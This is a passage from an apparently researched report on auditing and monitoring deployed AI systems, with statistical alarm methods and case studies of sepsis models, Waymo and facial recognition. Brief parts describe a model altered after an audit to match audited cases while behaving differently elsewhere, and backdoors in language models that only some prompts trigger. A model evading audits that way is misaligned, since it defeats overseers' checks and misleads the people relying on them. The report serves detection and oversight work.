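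Active fairness auditing goes back to Yan and Zhang's *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022), which estimates the difference between two groups' rates of positive decisions. With random sampling, halving the error takes about four times as many queries. For some simple linear models, an auditor who chooses queries well can halve the error with a roughly fixed number of extra queries. But the auditor has to know what family of models the company's system belongs to. The best deterministic method is also too slow to compute, so Yan and Zhang design a faster randomized one. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proves that even the best choice of queries requires a minimum number of them, which depends on the complexity of the model family.

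Yan and Zhang also consider a company that changes its model after the audit. The new model could match the auditor's records by giving the same answers on every audited case, yet treat everyone else differently. Their remedy is to keep querying until every model in the family that fits the answers has nearly the same gap. This can work for a small family of simple models. If the model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, an auditor who already knows one group's rate would have to query 96% of the other group to keep the error within two percentage points whatever the company did next. For a large neural network, it is more practical to check that the company is still running the version that passed.

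## Checking that a guarantee still holds after deployment

The guarantee can stop being true even if the vendor keeps running the version that passed. The hospital may open a stroke unit and start scanning sicker patients, or buy a scanner that produces noisier images. Doctors who come to trust the flags may order scans for milder symptoms, so that small, shallow bleeds make up more of the urgent cases. The guarantee can also fail because the vendor updates the model without telling anyone.

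Distribution shift, the statistical term for a change in the cases a model handles, isn't always a sign of trouble. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument that an effective model ought to change the setting it works in, so some shift would be a result of the model's success.

### Where the proof breaks

Conformal risk control allowed four misses among 99 urgent calibration scans on the assumption that the next urgent scan was equally likely to have any rank when all 100 were ordered by score. This assumption fails if, for example, the model misses 20% of urgent scans from a new scanner at the old threshold. The next urgent scan from that machine is then much more likely than the old ones to be among the lowest-scoring. If half of all urgent scans come from the new scanner and the rest still have a 5% miss rate,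 the overall miss rate is 12.5%. The formula still gives 5% because it uses only the old scans. The Clopper–Pearson bound has the same weakness, since it assumes that future scans have the same miss probability as the tested ones.

Many distribution shifts are harmless. For example, if a hospital sees twice as many bleeds one winter but they look the same as before, the miss rate does not change. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argue in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that an alarm should respond only to shifts that noticeably raise the risk, because needless alarms waste resources.

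People can't reliably tell by eye which changes in the data will harm a model's performance. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean handwritten digits, then tested it on digits they had blurred, scribbled over or moved sideways. Only moving the digit, which looks like the mildest change to a person, consistently raised the error rate by more than the permitted 10 percentage points. In a second test, on photographs with three levels of artificial fog, only the thickest fog did consistent harm.

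### Monitoring as a test of the limit

Podkopaev and Ramdas detect harmful shifts by comparing an upper bound on the model's risk before deployment with a lower bound on its average risk since. They compute the upper bound from a labelled sample. They update the lower bound as labels arrive, and it stays valid however often they check it. They raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a tolerance. The hospital could also replace the upper bound with a fixed limit, such as a 10% miss rate.

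An average since deployment reacts slowly after a good start. If the model misses 5% of its first 1,000 urgent scans and then 20%, the average doesn't reach 10% until another 500 urgent scans have gone by. Timans and colleagues instead test whether the risk is within the limit at every step. They use the betting method from adaptive audits, with a stake of

$$M_t=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\big(1+\lambda_i(z_i-\epsilon)\big),$$

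where *z*ᵢ is the loss on case *i*, ε is the limit and λᵢ is a bet placed before the result is known. With a limit of 10% and λ at 1.11, a miss doubles the stake and a catch multiplies it by 0.889, exactly as in the earlier example of a sceptic who bets on a 20% miss rate.

The 5% limit on false alarms at a stake of 20 still holds after a switch to a new scanner. It requires only that the next scan's chance of being a miss, given everything seen so far, is at most 10%. The scans can come from any source, and the cases need not be independent.

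A monitor can show that a guarantee no longer holds, but not that it will continue to hold. Timans and colleagues point out that if the cases never changed, the auditor could reverse the bets and establish that the model will stay within the limit. When the cases may shift in unknown ways, the auditor can't establish this.

### How long an alarm takes

Suppose the true miss rate rises from 10% to 20%. If the logarithm of the stake measures the evidence, each labelled urgent scan adds on average

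$$0.2\ln 2+0.8\ln 0.889\approx 0.044.$$

A stake of 20 corresponds to ln 20, or about 3.0, so the alarm takes roughly 67 urgent scans. At 500 urgent scans a year, that is seven weeks, plus the wait for confirmed diagnoses. Other increases give very different delays, even when the bet suits the new rate perfectly:

| New miss rate | Urgent scans until the alarm | Time at 500 a year | Misses above the 10% allowance |
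|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1,425 | Almost three years | 28 |
| 15% | 245 | Six months | 12 |
| 20% | 67 | Seven weeks | 7 |
| 30% | 20 | Two weeks | 4 |

*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) likewise finds that a related method takes longer to detect smaller increases in risk. The last column shows that a slight deterioration causes more excess misses before the alarm than a severe one, because it goes undetected for much longer.

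These delays also hold only if the stake is still 1 when the miss rate rises. If the model has already read a year's 500 urgent scans with a miss rate of exactly 10%, a fixed bet on 20% will have shrunk the stake to about a hundred-millionth. Recovering that loss takes about 410 scans, which brings the total delay to 480. Timans and colleagues show that the worst-case delay grows with the time before the shift.

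One remedy, which Podkopaev and Ramdas describe, is to start a new test at every scan and raise the alarm when any of them reaches the threshold. This weakens the guarantee against false alarms. With a threshold of 20, the average time to a false alarm is only guaranteed to be at least 20 scans. To raise that to 5,000 urgent scans, or ten years, the hospital would need a threshold of 5,000. The alarm would then come about 190 scans after a change, no matter when the change happened. That seems better than a test that gets slower every month if the hospital expects to use the product for years.

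Timans and colleagues take another route. Their bet drops to zero while the observed miss rate is below the limit, so the stake isn't worn down, and they can restrict the calculation to a window of recent cases. They compared this with simply raising an alarm when the observed average passed the limit. Each experiment monitored many candidate thresholds, with a 10% limit on risk and a 10% limit on false alarms, over 50 repetitions. The delays below are in labelled cases:

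| Data | Window | Delay, observed average | Thresholds with too many false alarms | Delay, betting | Thresholds with too many false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, with a growing share of outliers | None | 408 | 4.0% | 563 | 0% |
| Photographs, with a growing share of outliers | Last 50 | 77 | 71.3% | 349 | 0% |
| Satellite images from later years | Last 365 | 137 | 3.0% | 239 | 0% |
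| Sensor readings from a decaying ship turbine | Last 200 | 293 | 0% | 419 | 0% |

The observed average is always faster, but with a short window it is almost useless as an alarm. Betting is reliable but slow, and its delays varied a lot. On the satellite images, their standard deviation was 280 cases, more than the mean. Processing the photographs in batches of 50 cut the delay with the shorter window from 349 steps to 131, but those 131 steps used 6,550 labelled cases. A hospital with 500 urgent scans a year could not supply that many.

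### Late and missing labels

All of this assumes that someone establishes the right answer for each case, but according to *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023), these labels are usually unavailable when a detector needs them. In the hospital, staff may confirm a correct flag within the hour but discover a missed bleed only when the patient returns.

Podkopaev and Ramdas's method accepts labels that arrive late or in batches, but the hospital should still enter results in the order it took the scans. Otherwise the model will look better than it is until its misses are discovered, because correct detections are confirmed sooner.

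The easiest substitute for a confirmed diagnosis is the radiologist's report, but using it adds the assumption that radiologists and the model don't miss the same bleeds. Suppose there are 100 bleeds, the model misses 20, and the radiologists overlook ten of those 20 and no others. The records will show 90 bleeds and ten misses, a miss rate of 11%. A fixed bet on 20% loses money when the recorded rate is 11%, so the monitor would probably never raise an alarm, even though the true miss rate is double the limit.

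A second model can also predict where the first goes wrong. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, do this in four steps:

1. Train an error predictor on labelled cases, using only the inputs.
2. On other labelled cases, choose a cut-off for the predicted error that picks out as many high-error cases as possible, with at most 20% of its picks being wrong.
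3. After deployment, track the share of cases above the cut-off.
4. Raise an alarm when that share has risen by more than chance would explain.

The predictor can be poor as long as it ranks cases roughly correctly. In tests by Amoukou and colleagues, it usually explained less than 30% of the variation in errors. But the false-alarm guarantee now also assumes that cases the predictor wrongly picks out don't become more common after deployment. They found only small violations of this assumption in realistic settings.

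On artificial shifts in four datasets, the method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Tracking the average predicted error detected 67%, with 41% of alarms false. Real shifts were harder to detect. Income predictors trained on 2014 census data from individual US states were each tested on other states and years. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, with 1.9% of its alarms false, while tracking the average detected 1%. So an alarm deserves attention, but the method would miss about half of harmful shifts like these.

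Methods that use only inputs also cannot detect when the right answers change but the inputs stay the same. This would happen if the hospital widened its definition of "urgent". *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) avoids the need for labels by assuming that only the frequency of each class changes. For the scan model, this means assuming that bleeds still look the way they did before, which the hospital needs to check.

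The remaining option is to have people review a sample of cases. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) lists several methods for requesting expert labels on some of the cases. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few true labels with many machine-generated ones and still controls false alarms. Sampling requires that every case has a known chance of being selected and that the reviewers label the cases correctly.

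Sampled review also takes a lot of work when misses are rare. Suppose a hospital has 11,000 scans a year, 500 of them urgent, and the model misses 20% of the urgent ones. About 100 missed scans would then be among the roughly 10,500 that the model didn't flag, and a random review of 500 unflagged scans would find about five of them. Sampling low-confidence scans more often would find more, but the auditor would have to reweight the results. Even so, sampled review is probably the safest substitute, because its assumptions are about the hospital's own procedure, which the hospital can check.

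### Many hospitals at once

A vendor can pool evidence from all its customers. Suppose it monitors 50 hospitals, each with its own stake, and accepts a 5% overall chance of a false alarm. Under the standard Bonferroni approach, the vendor raises an alarm when any hospital's stake reaches 1,000, which is 50 times the threshold of 20 for a single hospital. If one hospital's miss rate rises to 20%, its stake takes about 156 urgent scans to reach 1,000, compared with 67 to reach 20.

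*Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) studies multiplying or averaging the stakes instead. Multiplying works extremely well if a silent update doubles the miss rate at all 50 hospitals. The natural logarithm of the product then grows by 50 times 0.044, or 2.2, with each round of scans, and the evidence passes the threshold after two scans per hospital. But if one hospital has bought a bad scanner and the other 49 still miss 10%, losing bets at the 49 shrink the product almost sixfold in each round, so the alarm never goes off.

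The proposed solution is a balanced test, which puts half the money on the average and half on the product. In this example, it would need about 171 scans to detect the one bad scanner and still only two per hospital to detect the update. But unlike averaging, multiplying requires the hospitals' results to be independent of one another.

Bharti and colleagues simulated 250 streams of data. When about 1% of them had a problem, the product test had not raised an alarm after 1,000 steps, while the balanced test was nearly as fast as Bonferroni. When 75% had a problem, the product and balanced tests both raised an alarm in under 50 steps, faster than the others. Results were similar for a medical image model across ten combinations of body part and imaging method. The model's predictions were noticeably biased on eight of the ten, and the balanced test was among the fastest to detect this.

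These tests check whether the average error is exactly zero in every stream. Few real models would pass forever, so a vendor should instead test each hospital's average error against a limit. An alarm from the product also doesn't identify which hospital has the problem.

### Detecting a changed model

An auditor who suspects a silent update can compare the model's behaviour with its earlier behaviour, without knowing any right answers. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, send the same prompts to the old and new versions and score each response, for example for toxicity. A small neural network φ learns from earlier prompts how the two sets of scores differ, and bets on the next pair. If the old version scores *b* and the new one *b*′, the stake is multiplied by

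$$\frac{1+\varphi(b)-\varphi(b')}{e^{\epsilon}}.$$

Here ε is a tolerance. A larger one makes the bet less favourable, so that only larger changes raise an alarm.

Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three small language models in stages, producing ten altered versions of each. With up to 2,000 responses, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time, and false alarms stayed below 5%. They also trained one of the models on unrelated tasks. The version that became most toxic was trained on tasks such as describing code and detecting stereotypes, and it was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less.

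A change the test detects may be an improvement. In a translation experiment, it needed only about 100 samples to detect a switch to a different model that translated much better. The test depends on a sound scoring method, and Richter and colleagues warn that it isn't designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors, which appear only on particular prompts.

A simpler check may be enough for the scan model. If the software always gives the same scan the same score, the hospital can rerun 100 stored scans every night. Even one different score would reveal an update sooner than the evidence from patients would.

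### What to do before the alarm

Vadlamani and colleagues argue that auditing should mean continuously monitoring whether a system violates its constraints and intervening when the risk becomes unacceptable. The parties have to agree on the constraints first. The paper's example is COMPAS, an American tool that predicts reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica judged it unfair because of its false-positive rates, while the developer judged it fair by a different measure. Continuous monitoring would not have settled that dispute, because the two sides disagreed about which measure to use.

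A more serious objection is that a monitor detects harm only after some has happened. If the miss rate doubles to 20% and diagnoses take three weeks to confirm, the model will process about 96 urgent scans before the alarm and miss about 19 of them, where the limit allows about ten. No choice of bet can prevent all of these extra misses, because they are the evidence that the miss rate has risen.

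A fallback rule can reduce it. The hospital could act at a stake of 5, which takes about 36 labelled scans instead of 67, and go back to reading scans in order of arrival while it investigates. The chance of ever doing so needlessly is up to 20%, which is tolerable if the fallback causes little disruption. A milder response would be to move to a more cautious threshold, using the list that Timans and colleagues' method keeps of thresholds that have not yet failed. But the method's false-alarm guarantee applies to each threshold separately, and doesn't cover a hospital that keeps switching among them.

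If the hospital stages the roll-out by first using a new version on a tenth of its scans, the monitor still needs about 67 labelled urgent scans from that tenth, with the same 13 or so misses among them. Staging therefore helps only during the three-week wait for diagnoses, when three urgent scans are exposed to the new version instead of 29. Running the new version silently alongside the old one is safer because it produces the same evidence without affecting any patient. But it can't show how doctors will change their behaviour once they see the flags, and it only works for changes the hospital knows about.

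Known changes should therefore end the guarantee at once, without waiting for statistical evidence. A new scanner, a software update or a new definition of "urgent" would each trigger withdrawal. So would a lack of data, because a monitor that receives no labels never raises an alarm. Missing data is a realistic worry. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 open-source projects and found that developers generally didn't log the fairness, privacy and explainability measures that a continuous audit would need. The hospital could require a minimum number of confirmed urgent scans each quarter and let the guarantee lapse if that number isn't reached.

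To restore a 10% guarantee at 95% confidence, the hospital would need a new random sample from its current patients and scanners. The sample would have to include either 29 urgent scans with no misses or 46 with at most one. The hospital would have to choose between these two tests before looking at the results.

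## What deployed systems show about promised and delivered performance

A hospital choosing a product has no monitoring data of its own, so it has to judge a vendor's claim partly by how earlier claims fared. Hospital alerts, driverless taxis and police cameras all have public records that allow some comparison of promised and delivered performance. None of the claims in those records had all six elements of a usable guarantee, and the missing elements explain much of what went wrong.

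### Sepsis alerts

In 2018 Epic Systems, a US maker of hospital record software, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The product's fact sheet gave an area under the curve (AUC) of 76% to 83%, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* (Becker's Hospital Review). AUC is the chance that a random patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient who doesn't, so 50% is no better than guessing.

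Researchers at the University of Michigan's hospital measured the Epic Sepsis Model's performance on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports an AUC of 63%. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, at an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model caught sepsis that clinicians had missed in only 7% of all patients with sepsis.

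Epic built and validated its sepsis model on 405,000 patient encounters, and the dispute was about how it measured performance. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but objects that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a model that reacts to the order can get credit for predicting what the doctor already suspected. The Michigan team discarded alerts that came after a clinician had intervened.

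A study at one hospital can't show how well the model performs at others, and results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites external validations with AUCs from 47% to 83%. The model performed as well as the fact sheet promised at some hospitals, but at least one had an AUC below 50%, which is worse than chance.

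Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. The company reported AUCs of 83% to 86% at three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems that use it:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
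| AUC | 82% | 85% | 90% | 92% |
| Score threshold that catches 60% of counted sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The claim held this time, to within about a percentage point at Michigan. The old model's AUC on the same patients ranged from 65% to 84%.

But a hospital needs to know how many cases it will miss at the threshold it uses, and AUC doesn't measure that. Suppose Epic had promised that a threshold of 37 catches 60% of sepsis cases. The promise would have held at Emory but not at Michigan, where the threshold had to be lowered to 14 to catch that share. At that setting, 87% of the flagged patients didn't have sepsis.

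Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 60% of the counted cases is only about 42% of all cases.

The design has other limits. A case counted as sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so the data omit sepsis that nobody treated. An alert could also prompt those orders and so help make its own prediction count as correct. Sepsis rates didn't change noticeably after the switch, which makes a large effect of this kind unlikely. All four systems had tuned the model first, so the results don't apply to a hospital that skips that step. The study also didn't measure whether the alerts saved lives.

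By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version. More than 100 organisations still used the first, four years after the Michigan result.

### Cleared devices, missing studies and recalls

Outsiders have repeatedly measured the performance of Epic's models, which is unusual. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025) found that half of the AI devices on the FDA's list had a reported clinical performance study at the time of approval, while a quarter were explicitly reported as having none. Only 2% of the studies were randomized trials. Fewer than a third gave results by sex and only a quarter covered age groups, so for most devices a buyer had no basis for working out a guarantee for patients over 80.

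Evidence that the devices help patients is even scarcer. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) attributes the shortage to the FDA's main route to market, clearance by equivalence to an older product. If the older product also lacked good evidence, the gap carries over to later products cleared by comparison with it.

Recalls are the closest thing to a public record of failure. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) found that missing information on clinical studies was among the factors most strongly linked to a higher risk of recall. Untested devices may well fail more often, but companies that skip studies probably differ from the rest in other ways too. Not every recall means a device was less accurate than promised. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled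 Medical Devices* (2025) sorts the causes into diagnostic errors, lost or delayed function, physical and biochemical hazards, and changes made after the product went on sale.

A recall also requires someone to notice the problem, and a scan model doesn't display an error message when it misses a bleed. In Stockholm, only a research study revealed how many bleeds the two weaker products missed. A device may therefore have no recalls because it works well or because nobody has checked it.

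### How many miles a driving claim needs

Driving has better records, because crashes are hard to overlook and cars count their own miles. The difficulty is that people seldom crash badly. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, worked out how far a driverless fleet would have to go to support three kinds of claim at 95% confidence:

| Claim | Deaths (human rate 1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
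|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than people, if the fleet has no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Better than people, if its true rate is 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The top row applies the rule of three again. The mileage in the bottom row gives an 80% chance of demonstrating the fleet's claimed safety. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish that the cars were safe before releasing them by test-driving alone.

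These figures are slightly optimistic because they treat the human death rate as known and fixed, but it fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013.

A much safer fleet, however, needs far fewer miles. If its death rate were a fifth of the human rate, it would have a better than 80% chance of proving itself safer within about 580 million miles. It could have up to two deaths over that distance and still show that it was safer. A large commercial service could drive that far, but only after years of carrying the public.

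### The driverless crash record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the US, is the company with enough miles to test such claims. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas and on the same types of road, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also raises the human rate because drivers never report an estimated 32% of these crashes to the police.

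| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Death alone | No figure | No figure | – | – |

(The counts follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals treat the human rate as exact.)

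The last row is blank because Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. Its total is just short of the 275 million miles that a fleet with no deaths would need for such a result, using a benchmark that covers all types of American roads.

The estimated reduction in injury crashes has barely changed as the distance driven has grown 38-fold. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that an early comparison at 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer injury crashes. This stability justifies some trust in the estimate, even though Waymo's researchers produced both the early and later figures and have refined the benchmark since.

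The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, has also done a partly independent check, using crash reports and mileage from Waymo. Its staff reviewed the crash reports for about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's rate of such crashes 68% below that of human drivers. This estimate is based on 64 crashes, which implies a range of roughly 59% to 75%. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost the same reduction as in Waymo's own figure.

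Results for single cities are much less reliable. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in both Los Angeles and Atlanta. Human drivers would have had about ten such crashes over the same distance in Los Angeles, so zero is impressive there. They would have had only about two in Atlanta, where average human driving would produce zero 15% of the time by chance.

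Several features of the data favour the fleet. Without the correction for unreported human crashes, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be 74%. Empty taxis are a bigger issue. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes happened with no passenger in the car. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of the driverless ones injured someone, compared with 66% of the human ones. Counting only occupied cars raises the driverless share to 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. This is good evidence that empty seats don't explain the whole result, but a passenger's own risk is probably still higher than the fleet's average.

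Operators also write the descriptions of their own crashes. Jang had a language model read these descriptions and decide who hit whom. The structured data on points of contact identified 26 crashes in which the driverless car hit the other party, but the model agreed on only seven. In 237 of the 512 crashes where the form named a police agency, the description never mentioned the police, which made the crash look too minor to report to them. An auditor who relied on the descriptions alone would get a more favorable view of the cars' safety than one who also used the structured data.

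The 271.3 million miles cover every version of the software that Waymo has used. Waymo pools the data because splitting the miles by version would weaken the statistics. The figures therefore describe the fleet's history, whereas a guarantee has to specify the software version it covers.

### Failures outside the benchmark

Waymo left freeways out of the comparison because it had driven too few miles on them. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure, and another had tried to pass highway police who were holding back traffic. Waymo pointed out that nobody was hurt at the construction site and there were no collisions.

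Waymo's ban from California freeways was the second halt to its freeway rides in the state that year, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes an earlier recall over the same kind of error. At the end of November, the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because of problems with closed freeway lanes and because cars didn't stay stopped when police signalled by hand, Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

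In 2025 Waymo issued a software recall because its cars had driven past stopped school buses with their stop signs out. Chen (2026), in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, reports that the federal road safety agency is now investigating whether the fix worked. Most of the incidents reported to the agency happened after the date Waymo gave for the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo mentioned no collisions in its recall filing.

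This is consistent with the 82% figure, which concerns injuries on other kinds of road, but it shows how much a crash rate can leave out. A car that passes a stopped school bus and hits nobody adds nothing to the crash count, although the same behaviour could kill a child on another day. A risk-sensitive audit could assign such an event its own loss. These violations are likely to be more common than the injuries they might cause, so an auditor needs fewer miles to detect a change in their rate. The weakness is that someone has to judge how often a violation would lead to an injury, and the crash data are too sparse to determine this.

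### Face recognition on the street

London's Metropolitan Police uses cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that from September 2024 to September 2025 the false-alert rate was 0.0003% of more than three million faces. Of the ten people falsely flagged, police didn't stop four and spoke briefly to the other six, according to Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*. The deployments led to 962 arrests over the same period, according to Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). All these numbers come from the police.

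Ten false alerts in three million faces are compatible with a true rate between about 1.6 and 6.1 per million. None of the ten led to a wrongful arrest, but with so few false alerts, the share that would lead to one could still be as high as 26% (95% upper bound).

Users also can't tell from a false-alert rate per face whether an alert is worth acting on. *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), published by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, reports that a British Transport Police trial at London railway stations scanned more than 330,000 faces and produced one false alert and no correct ones. That false-alert rate, about three per million, is almost exactly the same as the Metropolitan Police's, yet the street deployments produced roughly a hundred arrests for each false alert. The results differ because of how many wanted people walked past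 the cameras and how many of them the cameras detected.

Neither record is enough to tell those two explanations apart, because nobody knows which wanted people passed the cameras unnoticed. In laboratory-style trials, testers can fill this gap by putting volunteers on a watchlist, sending them past the cameras and counting how many the system misses at each threshold. The Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police carried out such tests with the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute. The results apply to street use only if the settings match. As with the scan model, the threshold matters, and so does the length of the watchlist. Doubling the list roughly doubles the false alerts, because the software compares each face with every entry. A claim of "0.0003%" is therefore incomplete without a threshold, a watchlist size and a miss rate, because a force could get a lower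 figure by setting the threshold so high that the system never raised an alert.

Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. The Metropolitan Police called the sample very small and said that any demographic imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether that is right depends on the share of Black people among those who passed the cameras. If the share was half, eight or more of the ten would be Black by chance 5.5% of the time, just short of the usual standard for significance. If it was 30%, this would happen about once in 600 times. Well under half of Londoners are Black, but the police may have put the cameras in places where the share was higher. A watchlist with many Black faces could also produce more false matches for Black passers-by, even if the software were equally accurate for everyone. To settle this, the police would need to publish the false alerts along with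 estimates of the share of Black people among passers-by and on the watchlist.

### Why some claims held up

Epic's two models come closest to a fair comparison, because they shared a vendor and a purpose and Michigan tested both. In those tests, the first model fell at least 13 percentage points short of the performance stated in its fact sheet, while the second came within about a point of its promised range. Before the second model, Epic addressed criticisms of how it had developed the first and let hospitals tune the product on their own patients. The improvement most likely came from matching the claim to the buyer's patients and definitions, but this isn't proven, because Epic also replaced the underlying algorithm.

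Waymo's injury figures fit the same pattern. They held on the kinds of road the benchmark covered, and the embarrassing failures came on freeways and in situations that an injury count doesn't cover. Splitting the results by severity also helped, because it showed that there was good evidence on injuries and none yet on deaths.

Independent studies exposed shortcomings in the first Epic model and supported the second, but they arrived late. The Michigan study appeared three years after Epic released the original model, and the study by Wong and colleagues appeared four years after the second model's release. Waymo opened its service to the public in 2020, and the IIHS study came out in 2026. In the meantime, hospitals and passengers had to rely mostly on the companies' own figures.

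Compulsory reporting has to cover usage as well as failures if outsiders are to calculate a failure rate. US regulators require driverless car companies to report crashes but not miles driven. IIHS identified 159 crashes serious enough to report to the police, and 70 of them involved Cruise, Zoox and other companies that don't publish their mileage, so nobody outside those companies can calculate a crash rate for them. A hospital would have the same problem if its vendor reported every missed bleed but not the number of urgent scans.

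This also means the systems with public records are probably not typical. A company with a poor crash rate has little reason to publish its mileage, and a hospital with the staff to validate a sepsis model is likely to be better at using one. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests how wide the range may be. It tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. The system had 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. Test scenarios aren't ordinary traffic, and nobody runs a large taxi service on that software, so its crash rate is weak evidence about Waymo's competitors, as is Waymo's own record.

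## Experiments on how people understand and use performance claims

Even if the vendor's claim that the scan model misses at most 5% of urgent scans is true, it prevents harm only if it leads someone to a better decision, such as reading the unflagged scans as carefully as before. Researchers have tested how such claims affect decisions mostly on members of the public doing ordinary tasks with AI advice, so the results are an imperfect guide to how radiologists would respond.

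### Stated accuracy and experienced accuracy

In 2019 Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach asked laypeople to predict the outcomes of speed dates with a model's help. People trusted the model more when the researchers said it was highly accurate, but this effect depended on how accurate the model then seemed in use. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) cites later evidence that observed accuracy often affects trust more than stated accuracy does.

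More trust isn't the goal, though. People need to follow the advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, and an overall accuracy figure doesn't separate those cases. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, had 272 Americans guess whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000, based on details such as age, job and education. Participants learned the right answer after each guess and earned a bonus for accuracy. The AI helper was right in 32 of the 40 cases. Each group had about 50 people:

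| What participants saw | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's suggestion | 79.0% |
| The suggestion, and a statement that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| The suggestion, with the AI's confidence in that case | 82.5% |
| The suggestion, with the AI's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. For the group that read the 80% statement, the gain over no AI was plausibly between −2 and +5 percentage points, so a modest benefit is possible. The statement made people follow the AI more often. Anyone who followed every suggestion would have scored 80%, more than the average in any of the first three groups.

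Case-by-case figures helped only when they were informative. Behzad and colleagues chose the cases so that about half of the AI's errors came with a suitably low figure and half with a misleadingly high one. People who saw these figures were more likely to reject the errors with low figures, and more likely to accept the errors with high figures, than people who saw only the AI's suggestion.

The scan model's 5% claim resembles the 80% statement. A hospital could use it to choose a product, but a radiologist couldn't use it to work out which unflagged scans to worry about.

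### Warning people about limitations

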